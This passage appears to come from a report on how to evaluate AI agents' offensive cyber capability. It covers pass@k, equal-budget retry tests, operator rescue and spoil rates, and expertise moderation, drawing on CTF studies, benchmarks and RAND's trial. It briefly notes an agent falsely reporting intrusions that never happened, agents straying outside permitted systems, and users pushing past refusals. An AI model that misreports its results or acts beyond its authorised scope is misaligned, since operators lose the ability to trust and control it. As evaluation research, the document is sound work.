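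Anthropic's 2024 policy, by contrast, said that cyber operations "require significant investigation", according to the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. That wording commits the company to study the subject but does not set a comparison. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, provides for risk reports and external review of them. These reports are a sensible place to set a baseline because they can name the models available to attackers at the time of writing.

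The Critical threshold for cyber avoids the problem of baselines because it concerns the agent alone. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates the threshold, which a model meets if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems "without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level, and in September it concluded that Astra had.

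OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the threshold as working "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker condition than working alone. A person who corrects the agent at two steps out of thirty is not guiding each step but has still intervened, so the run belongs in the team cell under the working rule for "alone". Whether Astra met the stricter wording depends on how much people did during the tests.

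In August, OpenAI also said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to better reflect future models and the environments they operate in. The Critical rating was still in use on 5 November, when OpenAI gave it to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. These results came from experts and the model working together, so they can't establish what the model does without human intervention, though OpenAI may have other evidence for the rating.

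## Whether an operator adds capability or only reliability

In the running example, an operator raises an agent's success rate from 0.40 to 0.60. The extra successes may come from targets that the agent could never have solved alone, or from targets that it would have solved on another try. The difference matters to anyone who relies on skilled attackers being scarce, because a group without an operator can rerun its agent, but rerunning doesn't help against a target that the agent can never solve alone.

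### Ceiling, reliability and pass@k

An agent's ceiling is the set of targets it can solve at least once in a large, stated number of runs. Its reliability is its success rate per run on those targets. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* uses "reach" for nearly the same idea as the ceiling.

An average over many targets mixes the two. Suppose a consistent agent solves the same 40 of 100 targets every time and never solves the others, while an erratic agent has a 40% chance on every target. Both succeed in 0.40 of runs. Evaluators can tell them apart with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* independent runs on the same target succeeds. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on analytical tasks, traces the measure to research on code generation in 2021. For a target that the agent solves with probability *p* per run,

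pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The evaluator calculates this for each target and then averages.

| | Consistent agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one run | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| At least one success in two runs | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| At least one success in four runs | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Success in both of two runs | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Running the consistent agent a second time solves no new targets. If an operator raises its success rate to 0.60, then in every 100 attempts at least 20 successes must be on targets the agent never solves alone, so the operator has added capability. The erratic agent can solve any target on some runs, so an operator can add only reliability, and running it twice without an operator solves more targets than the team does.

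The evaluator doesn't know *p* and has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the usual estimator, which is the share of all possible groups of *k* observed runs that contain at least one success. With 4 successes in 10 runs, 15 of the 45 possible pairs contain only failures, so the pass@2 estimate is 1 − 15/45, or 0.67. Putting the observed success rate of 0.40 into the formula would give 0.64, and estimates from this shortcut are slightly too low on average.

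Real agents fall between the two extremes. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a software engineering benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game tasks on its first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. An erratic agent with the same first-attempt rate would have solved about 18 within two attempts and 22 within three. The second attempt therefore added almost as many solved tasks as it would have for an erratic agent, but the third added only one.

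An agent can also be less reliable than another yet solve more tasks at least once. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks that involve repairing security flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 138 tasks every time, 44 sometimes and 68 never. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate per attempt was 6.6 percentage points lower, but it solved 92 tasks sometimes and slightly more tasks than Astra at least once. If intrusion followed the same pattern, an operator who added only reliability could improve results on about twice as many targets with DeepSeek as with Astra.

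Developers may be able to close a reliability gap without an operator by training a model to succeed more consistently at tasks it already completes sometimes. However, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* cautions that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what such training will achieve.

### The equal-budget retry test

A fair test of the operator gives the agent alone as many runs as the team's budget would buy. Suppose one agent run costs $10, about the average that AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports for its largest budget, and the operator's time costs $30. A team run then costs $40, enough for four runs of the agent alone. The erratic agent reaches 0.87 with four runs, so the operator is a poor use of the money. The consistent agent stays at 0.40 with four runs, so only adding the operator helps.

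The agent and the team may solve different targets, so comparing the totals is not enough. The table shows an invented agent with some targets of each kind. The last two columns give the number of targets solved.

| Targets | Agent's success per run | Team's success per run | Agent, four runs | Team, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 that the agent always solves | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 that it solves half the time | 0.50 | 0.75 | 37.5 | 30 |
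| 40 that it never solves | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 10 |
| **All 100** | **0.40** | **0.60** | **57.5** | **60** |

With enough runs, the agent alone would solve 60 targets, as many as the team solves in one run. But half of the operator's 20 extra successes are on targets that the agent never solves, so the operator adds capability as well as reliability. An evaluator can't see this from the totals and has to list the targets that the team solves and the agent never does. The team needs several runs too, because it would solve only about 10 of the 40 hardest targets in one run, but about 27 in four.

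How the evaluator divides the agent's budget can also affect whether the agent succeeds. AISI found that no model could complete The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network, with a budget below 30 million tokens, the units of text that models process. Ten runs of 10 million tokens would probably all fail, whereas one run of 100 million might succeed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting a budget across separate attempts helped least on tasks where the environment keeps its state. The comparison left out cyber tasks, but intrusions also take place in environments that keep their state. The test should include one long run as well as several short ones, and the agent should get credit for whichever works better.

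The evaluator could also use part of the budget to run a different agent. In *CWE-bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and Astra solved 17 that Opus never solved. An operator who helps one agent solve targets it never solves alone may therefore be adding no more than a second agent would. The evaluator should also have the operator attempt the same targets without the agent. If the operator can solve them alone, the team's new capability is the operator's own. Only targets that neither the operator nor the agent can solve alone show that they need each other.

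One objection to the pass@k test is that it assumes something can recognise the successful run. A CTF does this automatically by checking the flag, but an agent in a real network may report a success that never happened, as Claude sometimes did in the GTG-1002 campaign. If the operator's main contribution is to tell real successes from false ones, pass@k wrongly credits that work to the agent.

An evaluator can reset a target after every failure, but a failed intrusion may alert the defenders, so a real attacker may get only one or two attempts. An operator who adds only reliability could then matter a great deal. The retry test still shows whether an operator adds capability or only reliability, but it shows whether the operator is worth paying for only when a failure has no consequences beyond the cost of the attempt.

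### How many failures justify "never"

An agent that fails every run may still have a small chance of success. The table gives the highest success rate that remains plausible after a string of failures. An agent with a higher rate would fail that many times in a row less than 5% of the time.

| Failures without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.45 |
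| 10 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

Most evaluations are near the top of this table. *RangeFactory* (2026) built 1,148 simulated networks and ran each model once on each network in each condition. This design estimates an average success rate well, but it could not distinguish the consistent and erratic agents. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports success within three attempts, and McFadyen and colleagues used five runs per task.

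An agent can easily fail a few attempts in a row at a target it is able to solve. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 0.3, it would have had about a 17% chance of failing all of five attempts, and AISI would then have concluded that the range was beyond the model's ability.

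Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against the same deliberately vulnerable server. They fully compromised it in 85, 61, 56 and 25 runs, so all four were capable of the attack and differed only in reliability. The weakest model would fail three times in a row 42% of the time, and Erdem cites a survey that found earlier studies usually ran each model between 1 and 10 times. The study used one target and models that were old by 2026, so the rates themselves may not apply to current agents.

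The number of failures an evaluator needs depends on how many runs an attacker's budget covers. Suppose "never" means that the agent has less than a 10% chance of solving the target with the team's whole budget. To establish this with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs about 28 failures and no successes for every run the budget covers, or 114 failures for a budget of four runs. This is expensive, but it is necessary only on targets that the team has solved and the agent hasn't, and the evaluator can stop as soon as the agent succeeds once.

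With fewer runs, an agent's ceiling looks lower than it is. If an agent has a 5% chance of solving each of 40 hard targets on any given run and gets ten runs on each, about 24 of the targets will look unsolvable. If the team then solves any of these, that will look like new capability.

Evaluators also have to decide which failures count. In Erdem's study, all 39 of Claude Sonnet 4's failures happened because its provider's overloaded servers cut the runs short. An operator who restarted those runs might have raised the success rate from 61% to nearly 100% without adding any skill, and a script could have done the same. *RangeFactory* counts refusals and exhausted budgets as failures, whereas *Big Enough to Break Out* excludes refusals by the model's provider and runs in which the agent was still making progress when its budget ran out. Excluding such runs makes more sense when estimating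 a ceiling, because a run that ends early is weak evidence of what the agent could have done. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when the budget per run rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so repeated failure at the smaller budget doesn't show that an agent would fail with a larger one.

On some tasks, an agent alone is already about as capable and reliable as it could be with an operator's help. AISI reports, for example, that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cyber challenges.

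### The live CTF study

In a recent hacking contest run by Tang and colleagues, from William & Mary and IBM, people helped an agent after it had failed alone. The best of the twelve pairings of agent and model scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points unaided, and the developers' guidance on its five failures raised that to 5,700. The paper gives the cost of the unaided work as both $95.32 and $96.32.

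The results by challenge give some reason to think that the developers added capability. Each of the twelve pairings attempted each of the five challenges three times, and all 36 attempts at each challenge failed. Two of the five were solved with guidance, including a reverse engineering challenge that only about 2% of the human teams solved.

But 36 failures by different agents are weaker evidence than 36 by the same one. Many of the pairings solved few challenges of any kind, and all used models from the same family. The best pairing failed only three times on each of the five challenges, so its success rate on any of them could have been as high as 0.63. Even if the two next-best pairings had the same success rate, a rate as high as 0.28 would still be plausible after the three pairings' nine failures.

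The design also can't show whether the operators added capability or only reliability, because the second round had no unaided runs for comparison and covered only failures, where bad luck is most likely to have played a part. The operators had also built the agent. They knew how it worked and which challenges it had failed, so even if they did add capability, other operators might not.

The paper describes three interventions on the reverse engineering challenge. Each is a different kind of help that an evaluator could try to provide without an operator.

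| What the operator did | Kind of help | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied a file that a firewall had blocked | Missing resource | Put the file in the test environment before every run |
| Stopped repeated attempts to launch a program and suggested another approach | Breaking a loop, with some knowledge | A script that detects repetition, or a new run |
| Checked part of the agent's work, then told it to read more of the program | Adding knowledge | General advice in the instructions for every target |

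The agent's failure without the missing file is little evidence of what it can do. It had no legitimate way to get the file, so it might have failed a hundred times in that environment and succeeded at once in another. The same is true of the display that the program needed. In both cases, the test environment may be the reason the agent never succeeds.

Software can break a loop without a person's help. Erdem's software prompted the model to stop repeating itself whenever three consecutive responses began the same way, and to move on when it stayed too long in one phase. Such runs still count as agent-alone under the working rule for "alone", because the criteria were set in advance. Starting a new run may also avoid the loop, unless the agent makes the same mistake every time.

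The last intervention is the best candidate for added capability, because it depended on a judgement about what this agent had got right so far. Results from another challenge in the contest, on the firmware of an unfamiliar device, give some evidence that knowledge matters. Tang and colleagues read the logs of three agents that failed it and found that lack of specialist knowledge was the most common problem. One student team working with the chat assistant completed the first part, further than any agent got alone, while another team made no progress. Measuring the effect of the operator's expertise would take a larger study than this comparison of two teams on one challenge.

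Tang and colleagues attribute most of the agents' failures to loops and to limits of their tools or environment. If so, better software could eliminate many of the cases where an operator now seems necessary.

### AutoPenBench and its successors

*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, found a much larger gain from human help. It tested agents built on GPT-4o on 33 targets. The autonomous agent solved 7 (21%) and the assisted agent solved 21 (64%). On the 11 targets with publicly known flaws from real software, assistance raised the number solved from 1 to 8.

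The operator divided the goal into smaller tasks and gave them to the agent one at a time, choosing each one after reading the agent's report on the last. The assisted agent's software also cleared its working memory after every task and kept only the report. Gioacchini and colleagues credit both changes with improving the results. Software could clear the memory on a schedule without an operator, so the gain of 43 percentage points combines the operator's effect with the effect of a different software design.

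The autonomous agent was able to solve at least one of the targets that only the assisted agent solved in the main test. When Gioacchini and colleagues gave the autonomous agent ten more runs on this target, it exploited the flaw in 40% of them. The paper also reports that it detected the flaw in only 30%, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. At a 40% success rate, three unaided runs would have a 78% chance of solving the target at least once.

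The other extra successes could reflect either new capability or better reliability. An agent with a one-in-three chance on each of 21 targets would typically solve 7 of them in a single pass, so the main results alone can't rule out that assistance added only reliability. That extreme is unlikely, because the autonomous agent solved one easy target in all ten repeated runs, so its chances were not the same on every target. But only repeated runs on the remaining targets would show how much of the gain was new capability.

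Later work on the benchmark mostly tests agents alone. *Pentest-R1* (2025) trained a small model that solved 24.2% of the targets without guidance, compared with 21.2% for GPT-4o. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes another system that completed nearly 80% of its sub-tasks, but an agent can do that and still fail to break in. Neither result shows what an operator would have added to the same agent.

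*APT-Agent* (2026) compares an autonomous agent with a system that has a person in the loop. APT-Agent succeeded in 59 of 70 runs (84%), while PentestGPT with a person succeeded in 19%. These are different systems, so the gap doesn't measure the operator's effect. The scoring also works against the operator, since any PentestGPT run that needed more than three human interventions counted as a failure. This rule keeps the comparison close to autonomous operation, but it also fails runs in which an operator may have helped the system do something it couldn't do alone.

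The operator in *Big Enough to Break Out* had even less scope to help. An older version of PentestGPT, running the Kimi K2.5 model, proposed commands, and the operator ran them and returned the output without choosing actions or correcting the plan. The older version solved one of three targets, while a newer autonomous version running Claude Opus 4.8 solved all three. The operator supplied the older version's missing ability to run commands, which the newer version did not need from a person.

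The older system completed about half the sub-tasks on the two targets it never solved. Its stalled runs seemed to fail at planning, since the agent had evidence of a way forward but never acted on it. Better notes on what it had explored did not help. An operator allowed to comment on the plan might have ended those stalls, but a fresh run might have too. Rerunning the agent from the point of the stall, with and without a hint, would show whether the hint made the difference.

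## When an operator lowers the agent's performance

A hint that helps a stuck agent on one run can derail an agent that was about to succeed on another. If this happens often enough, the team succeeds less often than the agent would alone, an effect called negative complementarity. An evaluator can detect it only by also running the agent alone on targets it can solve. Tang and colleagues could not have detected it, because people helped only after the agent had failed.

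### Worse than the agent, or worse than the better party

A team can do worse than its better member even if the operator does the agent no harm. The rates below are invented.

| Case | Human alone | Agent alone | Team | Operator's effect on the agent | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger operator | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Stronger agent | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
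| Team worse than both | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

Whichever party is stronger would do better alone, but a weaker agent still gains from the operator's help. Synergy is therefore below zero in every row, while the operator lowers the agent's performance only in the last two. A study that finds a team did worse than its better member also has to compare the team with the AI alone to show that people make AI worse.

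### Evidence from other kinds of work

The largest body of evidence comes from two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues. The first, published in 2024, mostly covers older kinds of AI, and the second, from October 2026, covers only generative AI. Both report effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. This allows comparison across tasks scored in different units. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.35 is a shortfall of 3.5 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

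| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team compared with human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better party | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effects behind the comparison with the better party | 370 | 171 |
| Experiments behind that comparison | 106 | 54 |

The 2026 comparison with people alone draws on 420 papers. In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but the teams did worse than the better of the two working alone. The 95% confidence intervals for the two shortfalls overlap (−0.39 to −0.07 and −0.52 to −0.18), so the larger shortfall isn't evidence that teamwork has got worse. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight outlying experiments, the 2026 shortfall shrank to −0.20.

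Neither shortfall measures how much people lowered the AI's performance, because the better party was sometimes the human. The supplement to the 2024 paper compares teams directly with the AI alone. Teams scored 0.30 higher, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62, so there is no clear evidence that people made the AI worse on average. But adding a person lowered performance by 0.53 where the AI was stronger and raised it by 2.20 where the human was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it.

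Part of the shortfall may come from choosing the better single party by its observed score. Suppose the human, the agent and the team all have a true success rate of 0.40, and each gets 20 runs. The higher of the two solo scores will average about 0.46 by chance, so the team's measured synergy will average about −0.06 even though its true success rate is no lower. More runs reduce this bias.

The 2026 analysis has further weaknesses. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI system found no wrong figures in another 30, but different models can make the same mistakes. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and those may be unusual. About 94% of the variation in the comparison with the better party comes from something other than sampling error, so the average poorly predicts the result for any particular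 kind of work.

Intrusion also differs from most of the tasks in these studies. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and most tasks involved choosing among set options or estimating a number. Synergy was 0.19 on open-ended tasks, which are closer to intrusion, but the interval included zero. The 2026 analysis found better synergy when people and AI handled different parts of a task, as when an operator picks the target and the agent does the rest, but this finding is exploratory. The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that one party cannot perform alone, the ones where an operator could add capability.

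The average shortfall is therefore weak evidence about intrusions. The result for stronger AI is more relevant, because current agents already solve many existing challenges on every attempt.

### Rescued and spoiled runs

A simple model shows how the same operator could help a weak agent and harm a strong one. If the agent alone succeeds with probability *p*, then

team success = *p* + *r*(1 − *p*) − *sp*

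The rescue rate, *r*, is the fraction of the agent's would-be failures that the operator turns into successes. The spoil rate, *s*, is the fraction of the agent's would-be successes that the operator turns into failures.

Suppose *p* = 0.40, *r* = 0.40 and *s* = 0.10. In 100 runs, the agent alone would win 40 and lose 60. The operator saves 24 of the 60 losses and spoils 4 of the 40 wins, so the team wins 60, as in the running example. If the agent improves to *p* = 0.90 and the operator's skill stays the same, the operator has fewer losses to save and more wins to spoil. The operator now saves 4 of 10 losses and spoils 9 of 90 wins, so the team wins 85, five fewer than the agent would win alone.

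| Agent alone | Rescued per 100 runs | Spoiled per 100 runs | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 36 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.40 | 24 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 9 | 0.85 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 |

Rescues and spoiled runs balance when the agent's success rate *p* equals *r*/(*r* + *s*), which is 0.80 for this operator. Above that point, the operator spoils more runs than they rescue. When *p* is 0.90, an operator's rescue rate must be more than nine times their spoil rate to improve results, and when *p* is 0.99, it must be more than 99 times the spoil rate.

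If intervening half as often halved both rates, the balance point would stay the same. The operator would harm a strong agent less but would also help a weak one less. To remain useful as agents improve, operators have to get better at choosing when to intervene.

Separating *r* from *s* takes repeated runs, because the two success rates alone don't determine them. An operator who rescues a third of failures and never spoils a run would also raise an agent's success rate from 0.40 to 0.60, but would raise a rate of 0.90 to 0.93 instead of lowering it to 0.85.

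An operator who only runs the agent's commands, like the one in *Big Enough to Break Out*, has almost no chance to rescue or spoil an intrusion. The operator's rates of doing either should be close to zero when compared with a script that does the same job.

### Whether the rates stay fixed

The model assumes that *r* and *s* stay the same as agents improve, so it may overstate or understate how much the operator helps. A stronger agent's remaining failures are probably harder, so an operator may rescue fewer of them. If *r* has fallen to 0.10 when the agent's own success rate is 0.90, the team's success rate is only 0.82. But a stronger agent may also recover from bad advice, and operators may interrupt it less. If *s* instead falls to 0.02 and *r* stays at 0.40, the team's rate is 0.92 and the operator still helps.

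Some evidence comes from *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining. Each model worked alone and then with a simulated human, played by GPT-4.1, as an equal partner. The partner raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points across the models. The highest rescue rate was 65.4%, when GPT-4.1 as the agent worked with the partner and solved 17 of the 26 research tasks it had failed alone.

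The benchmark's design favours the human. Its reviewers were told to reject any task that an agent with the same information, tools and permissions could complete identically without a person, and the simulated humans often held facts that the agent lacked. An operator attacking an unfamiliar target has no such facts. The coding tasks are a fairer test because the agent starts with the full specification. Wu and colleagues report the rescue rates for these tasks, and the spoil rates can be calculated from the success rates.

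| Agent, on 115 coding tasks | Solved alone | Failures rescued | Successes spoiled | Solved with simulated human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45 | 24 of 70 (34%) | 9 of 45 (20%) | 60 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42 | 29 of 73 (40%) | 20 of 42 (48%) | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 | 40 of 85 (47%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 23 of 92 (25%) | 13 of 23 (57%) | 33 |

The fifth model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved only two tasks in either condition. Among the other four, the spoil rate ranged from 20% to 57%, even though the simulated human was the same throughout. The rates therefore depend on the agent as well as the operator, and an evaluator can't apply rates measured with one agent to another. The strongest agent had the lowest spoil rate, which suggests that better agents may be harder to derail. The pattern is weak, though, because GPT-4.1-mini did nearly as well alone and had more than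 twice the spoil rate.

Chance may account for some of the apparent rescues and spoiled runs, because each model had only one run per task in each condition. If an agent had a 40% chance of solving each task, an operator who did nothing would seem to rescue about 40% of its failures and spoil about 60% of its successes. Wu and colleagues used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

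The partner lowered the success rate in 4 of the 30 combinations of model and field. For example, DeepSeek-V3 completed 11 of the 100 telecom tasks alone but 6 with the partner, and GPT-4.1 went from 5 to 3 of the 31 airline tasks. These numbers are small, but they show that a weak agent can also do worse with help. On telecom, DeepSeek-V3 and the partner completed only 2 of the 89 tasks that the model had failed alone, and they failed 7 of the 11 that it had completed.

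### How operators do damage

An operator can interrupt an agent that is on the right path. In tests with GPT-4.1, Wu and colleagues gave the simulated human a more active role than in an equal partnership by having it volunteer information at a fixed point. The overall success rate rose from 52.2% to 63.5% in coding and from 66.7% to 70.0% in research. The change rescued 27 tasks but lost 13 that the equal partnership had solved. An AI judge attributed seven of these losses to premature intervention and six to redundant or distracting input.

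The judge attributed none of the 13 losses to misleading input. This is weak evidence that wrong directions are rare, because the simulated human supplied relevant information that the researchers had prepared, while a real operator can be wrong about the target. The task of detecting fake hotel reviews in the 2024 meta-analysis is a closer parallel, because people who were less accurate than the AI lowered its score. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right about the cause, an operator who knows less than the agent will tend to redirect it at the wrong moments.

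Waiting for approval can also lower an agent's success rate. If an agent needs approval for 30 steps and each approval takes ten minutes, it spends five hours of an eight-hour limit waiting. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) describes the original PentestGPT's reliance on a person to run its commands as a bottleneck, but does not measure how many targets were lost to the delay. In one of the airline tasks in *HAS-BENCH*, giving the human more authority increased the number of turns by 50% without changing the result. Such a delay lowers the success rate only if it makes the run exceed its limit, so the harm depends partly on how much time the evaluator allows.

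An operator who passes on only part of what happened, or gives the agent one sub-task at a time, may leave out something the agent needs. There is little direct evidence that this harms performance. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an earlier study in which collaboration improved performance, but communication problems added steps when the users were simulated. Less context can also help, as it may have in AutoPenBench, where the assisted agent's software cleared its memory after each sub-task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* also cites several studies in which computer-using agents did better with a person involved than alone.

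People who use a strong model badly can score worse than the model does alone, as Zhang and colleagues' study of biology novices shows. On most of the benchmarks with model-only data, the best model outscored the novices who had access to models.

| Benchmark | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) |
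| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model) |

On the molecular biology test, the novices scored about half as much as a model alone. If they had all used that model, they would have had to change or discard at least 49% of its correct answers, and more if they corrected any of its wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants were not getting the best from the models, which suggests poor prompting, and that they may also have trusted the models too little. About 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and participants who deferred more tended to score higher. Novices who can't recognise a correct answer may reject it when they try to verify it, though verification is normally sensible.

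The comparison probably overstates how much the novices lowered performance. It uses the model that turned out to score best, while the novices had to choose among several without knowing which was best. Only ten people did the written tests, and most received an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, so they had less reason to try hard than an attacker would.

The result on Humanity's Last Exam, where the novices beat the best model, is also uncertain. Participants could search the internet as well as question several models. A few found the exam's questions posted online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on that exam early. The novices' advantage may come more from better access to information than from skill in directing a model.

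### Accepting fewer successes

An operator may deliberately give up some successes for something that the success criterion leaves out, such as staying undetected, keeping to the agreed targets or confirming that the results are real. Suppose an agent alone succeeds in 90 of 100 runs but strays outside the permitted systems in 20 of those 90. With an operator who blocks risky steps, it succeeds in 85 runs and strays in only 2 of those 85. The operator lowers the total number of successes by 5 but raises the number that stay within the permitted systems from 70 to 83.

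Experiments with simulated humans offer some support for this argument. *HAS-BENCH* includes 35 tasks in which certain actions require a person's permission. Adding a simulated human raised the share of these tasks with no unauthorised action by an average of 26.9 percentage points across the five models. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue that in fields such as radiology, a person who prevents rare but very serious errors may be worth including even if the AI is more accurate on average.

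The same argument affects estimates of misuse. An attacker who needs to stay undetected might keep an operator even if the operator lowers the success rate. The higher of the team and agent-alone rates would then overstate what that attacker gains, unless both rates count only undetected intrusions.

However, an evaluator could use this reasoning to excuse any operator who does badly. To prevent that, the evaluator should add stealth, scope or verification to the success criterion before the trial and score the agent-alone runs by the same criterion. Software might also provide some of the protection an operator does, for example by automatically blocking systems outside the agreed list. A trial that credits the operator with keeping the agent within scope should therefore also test the agent alone with that block in place.

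## How the operator's expertise changes the result

The success rates for humans and teams in the running example are averages over different people. An expert may gain more or less from an agent than a beginner does. Statisticians call a characteristic that changes the size of an effect a moderator. The operator's expertise can moderate both how much the agent adds to the person's success rate and how much the person adds to the agent's.

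An operator's expertise includes both security knowledge and skill in using AI. Security knowledge means knowing how systems fail and where to look. Skill in using AI means knowing how to set out a task, what context to supply and when to distrust an answer. A veteran security tester may have little practice with AI, while a programmer who works with agents every day may know little about security.

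### Levelling, amplifying or replacing skill

Suppose half the operators in the running example are novices who succeed in 0.05 of runs without an agent, and half are experts who succeed in 0.35. The average is still 0.20. The table shows what three hypotheses might predict once both groups have an agent.

| Hypothesis | Agent alone | Novice with agent | Expert with agent | Novice's uplift | Expert's uplift |
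|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI levels skill | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| AI amplifies skill | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Expertise stops mattering | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Levelling shrinks the gap between the groups from 0.30 to 0.10, and amplification widens it to 0.40. The team rate averages 0.60 in both cases, so the four cells of the running example fit either hypothesis. To tell the hypotheses apart, an evaluator has to report the cells separately for each skill group. If the rates are compared as ratios instead of differences, the amplification row also looks like levelling, because the agent multiplies the novice's rate by 8 and the expert's by 2.3.

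An AI agent can narrow the gap between novices and experts while experts remain the better operators. In the first row, the novice gains more from the agent, but the expert adds 0.25 to the agent's own success rate and the novice adds only 0.15. Because both groups use the same agent, the group that succeeds more often with it is adding more. Expertise still matters unless the two groups succeed equally often with the agent. Estimating how many new attackers an agent could create requires the uplifts (how much each group gains from the agent), while choosing who should direct it requires the team rates (how often each group succeeds with it).

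### RAND's randomised trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 participants challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half could use chatbots running models that included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

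The trial compared novices with "technical participants", some of whom had a cybersecurity background. Neither group consisted of expert hackers, so the results show how AI affects people with low or moderate skill, but not how it affects experts.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three attack chains, each covering an operation from start to finish. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most estimates of AI's effect were not statistically significant in either group.

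Aguirre and colleagues fairly describe the larger gain for novices as limited evidence of skill-levelling. Assuming four equal groups of about 39 participants, chance could have moved each uplift by about 20 points in either direction, and the difference between the two uplifts by about 30. The observed difference of 13 points is therefore compatible with equal gains, or even a larger gain for the technical group.

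Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, without making them better at every later task. That would explain why technical participants, who already had the basics, gained less. It also suggests that AI narrowed the gap between the two groups only superficially, because novices who got through the first questions still had to do the parts that nearly everyone failed.

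Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either. If AI helped weaker novices finish, the finishers with AI were less skilled on average than those without it, and the comparison would understate how much AI sped up individuals.

Refusals reduced the uplift from AI. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with safeguards, which may be smaller than the uplift from the same models without them.

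### Low starting points and apparent levelling

Novices can gain more from AI than experts even if it affects both groups in the same way. Suppose novices would complete a chain 10% of the time without AI and technical participants 30% of the time. Suppose also that, for both groups, AI turns 24% of would-be failures into successes and, by misleading people, 40% of would-be successes into failures. AI would then raise the success rate from 10% to 27.6% for novices and from 30% to 34.8% for technical participants.

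| Per 100 attempts | Succeed without AI | Rescued by AI | Spoiled by AI | Succeed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10 | 22 | 4 | 28 |
| Technical participants | 30 | 17 | 12 | 35 |

The gains are 18 and 5 points, the same as RAND's. These rates are invented, but they show how a floor effect can look like skill-levelling. People who almost always fail have few successes to lose, so AI's mistakes barely affect their score, while the same mistakes cancel most of the benefit for people who were doing better. The novices do catch up in this example, but not because they use AI better or because it supplies what they lack.

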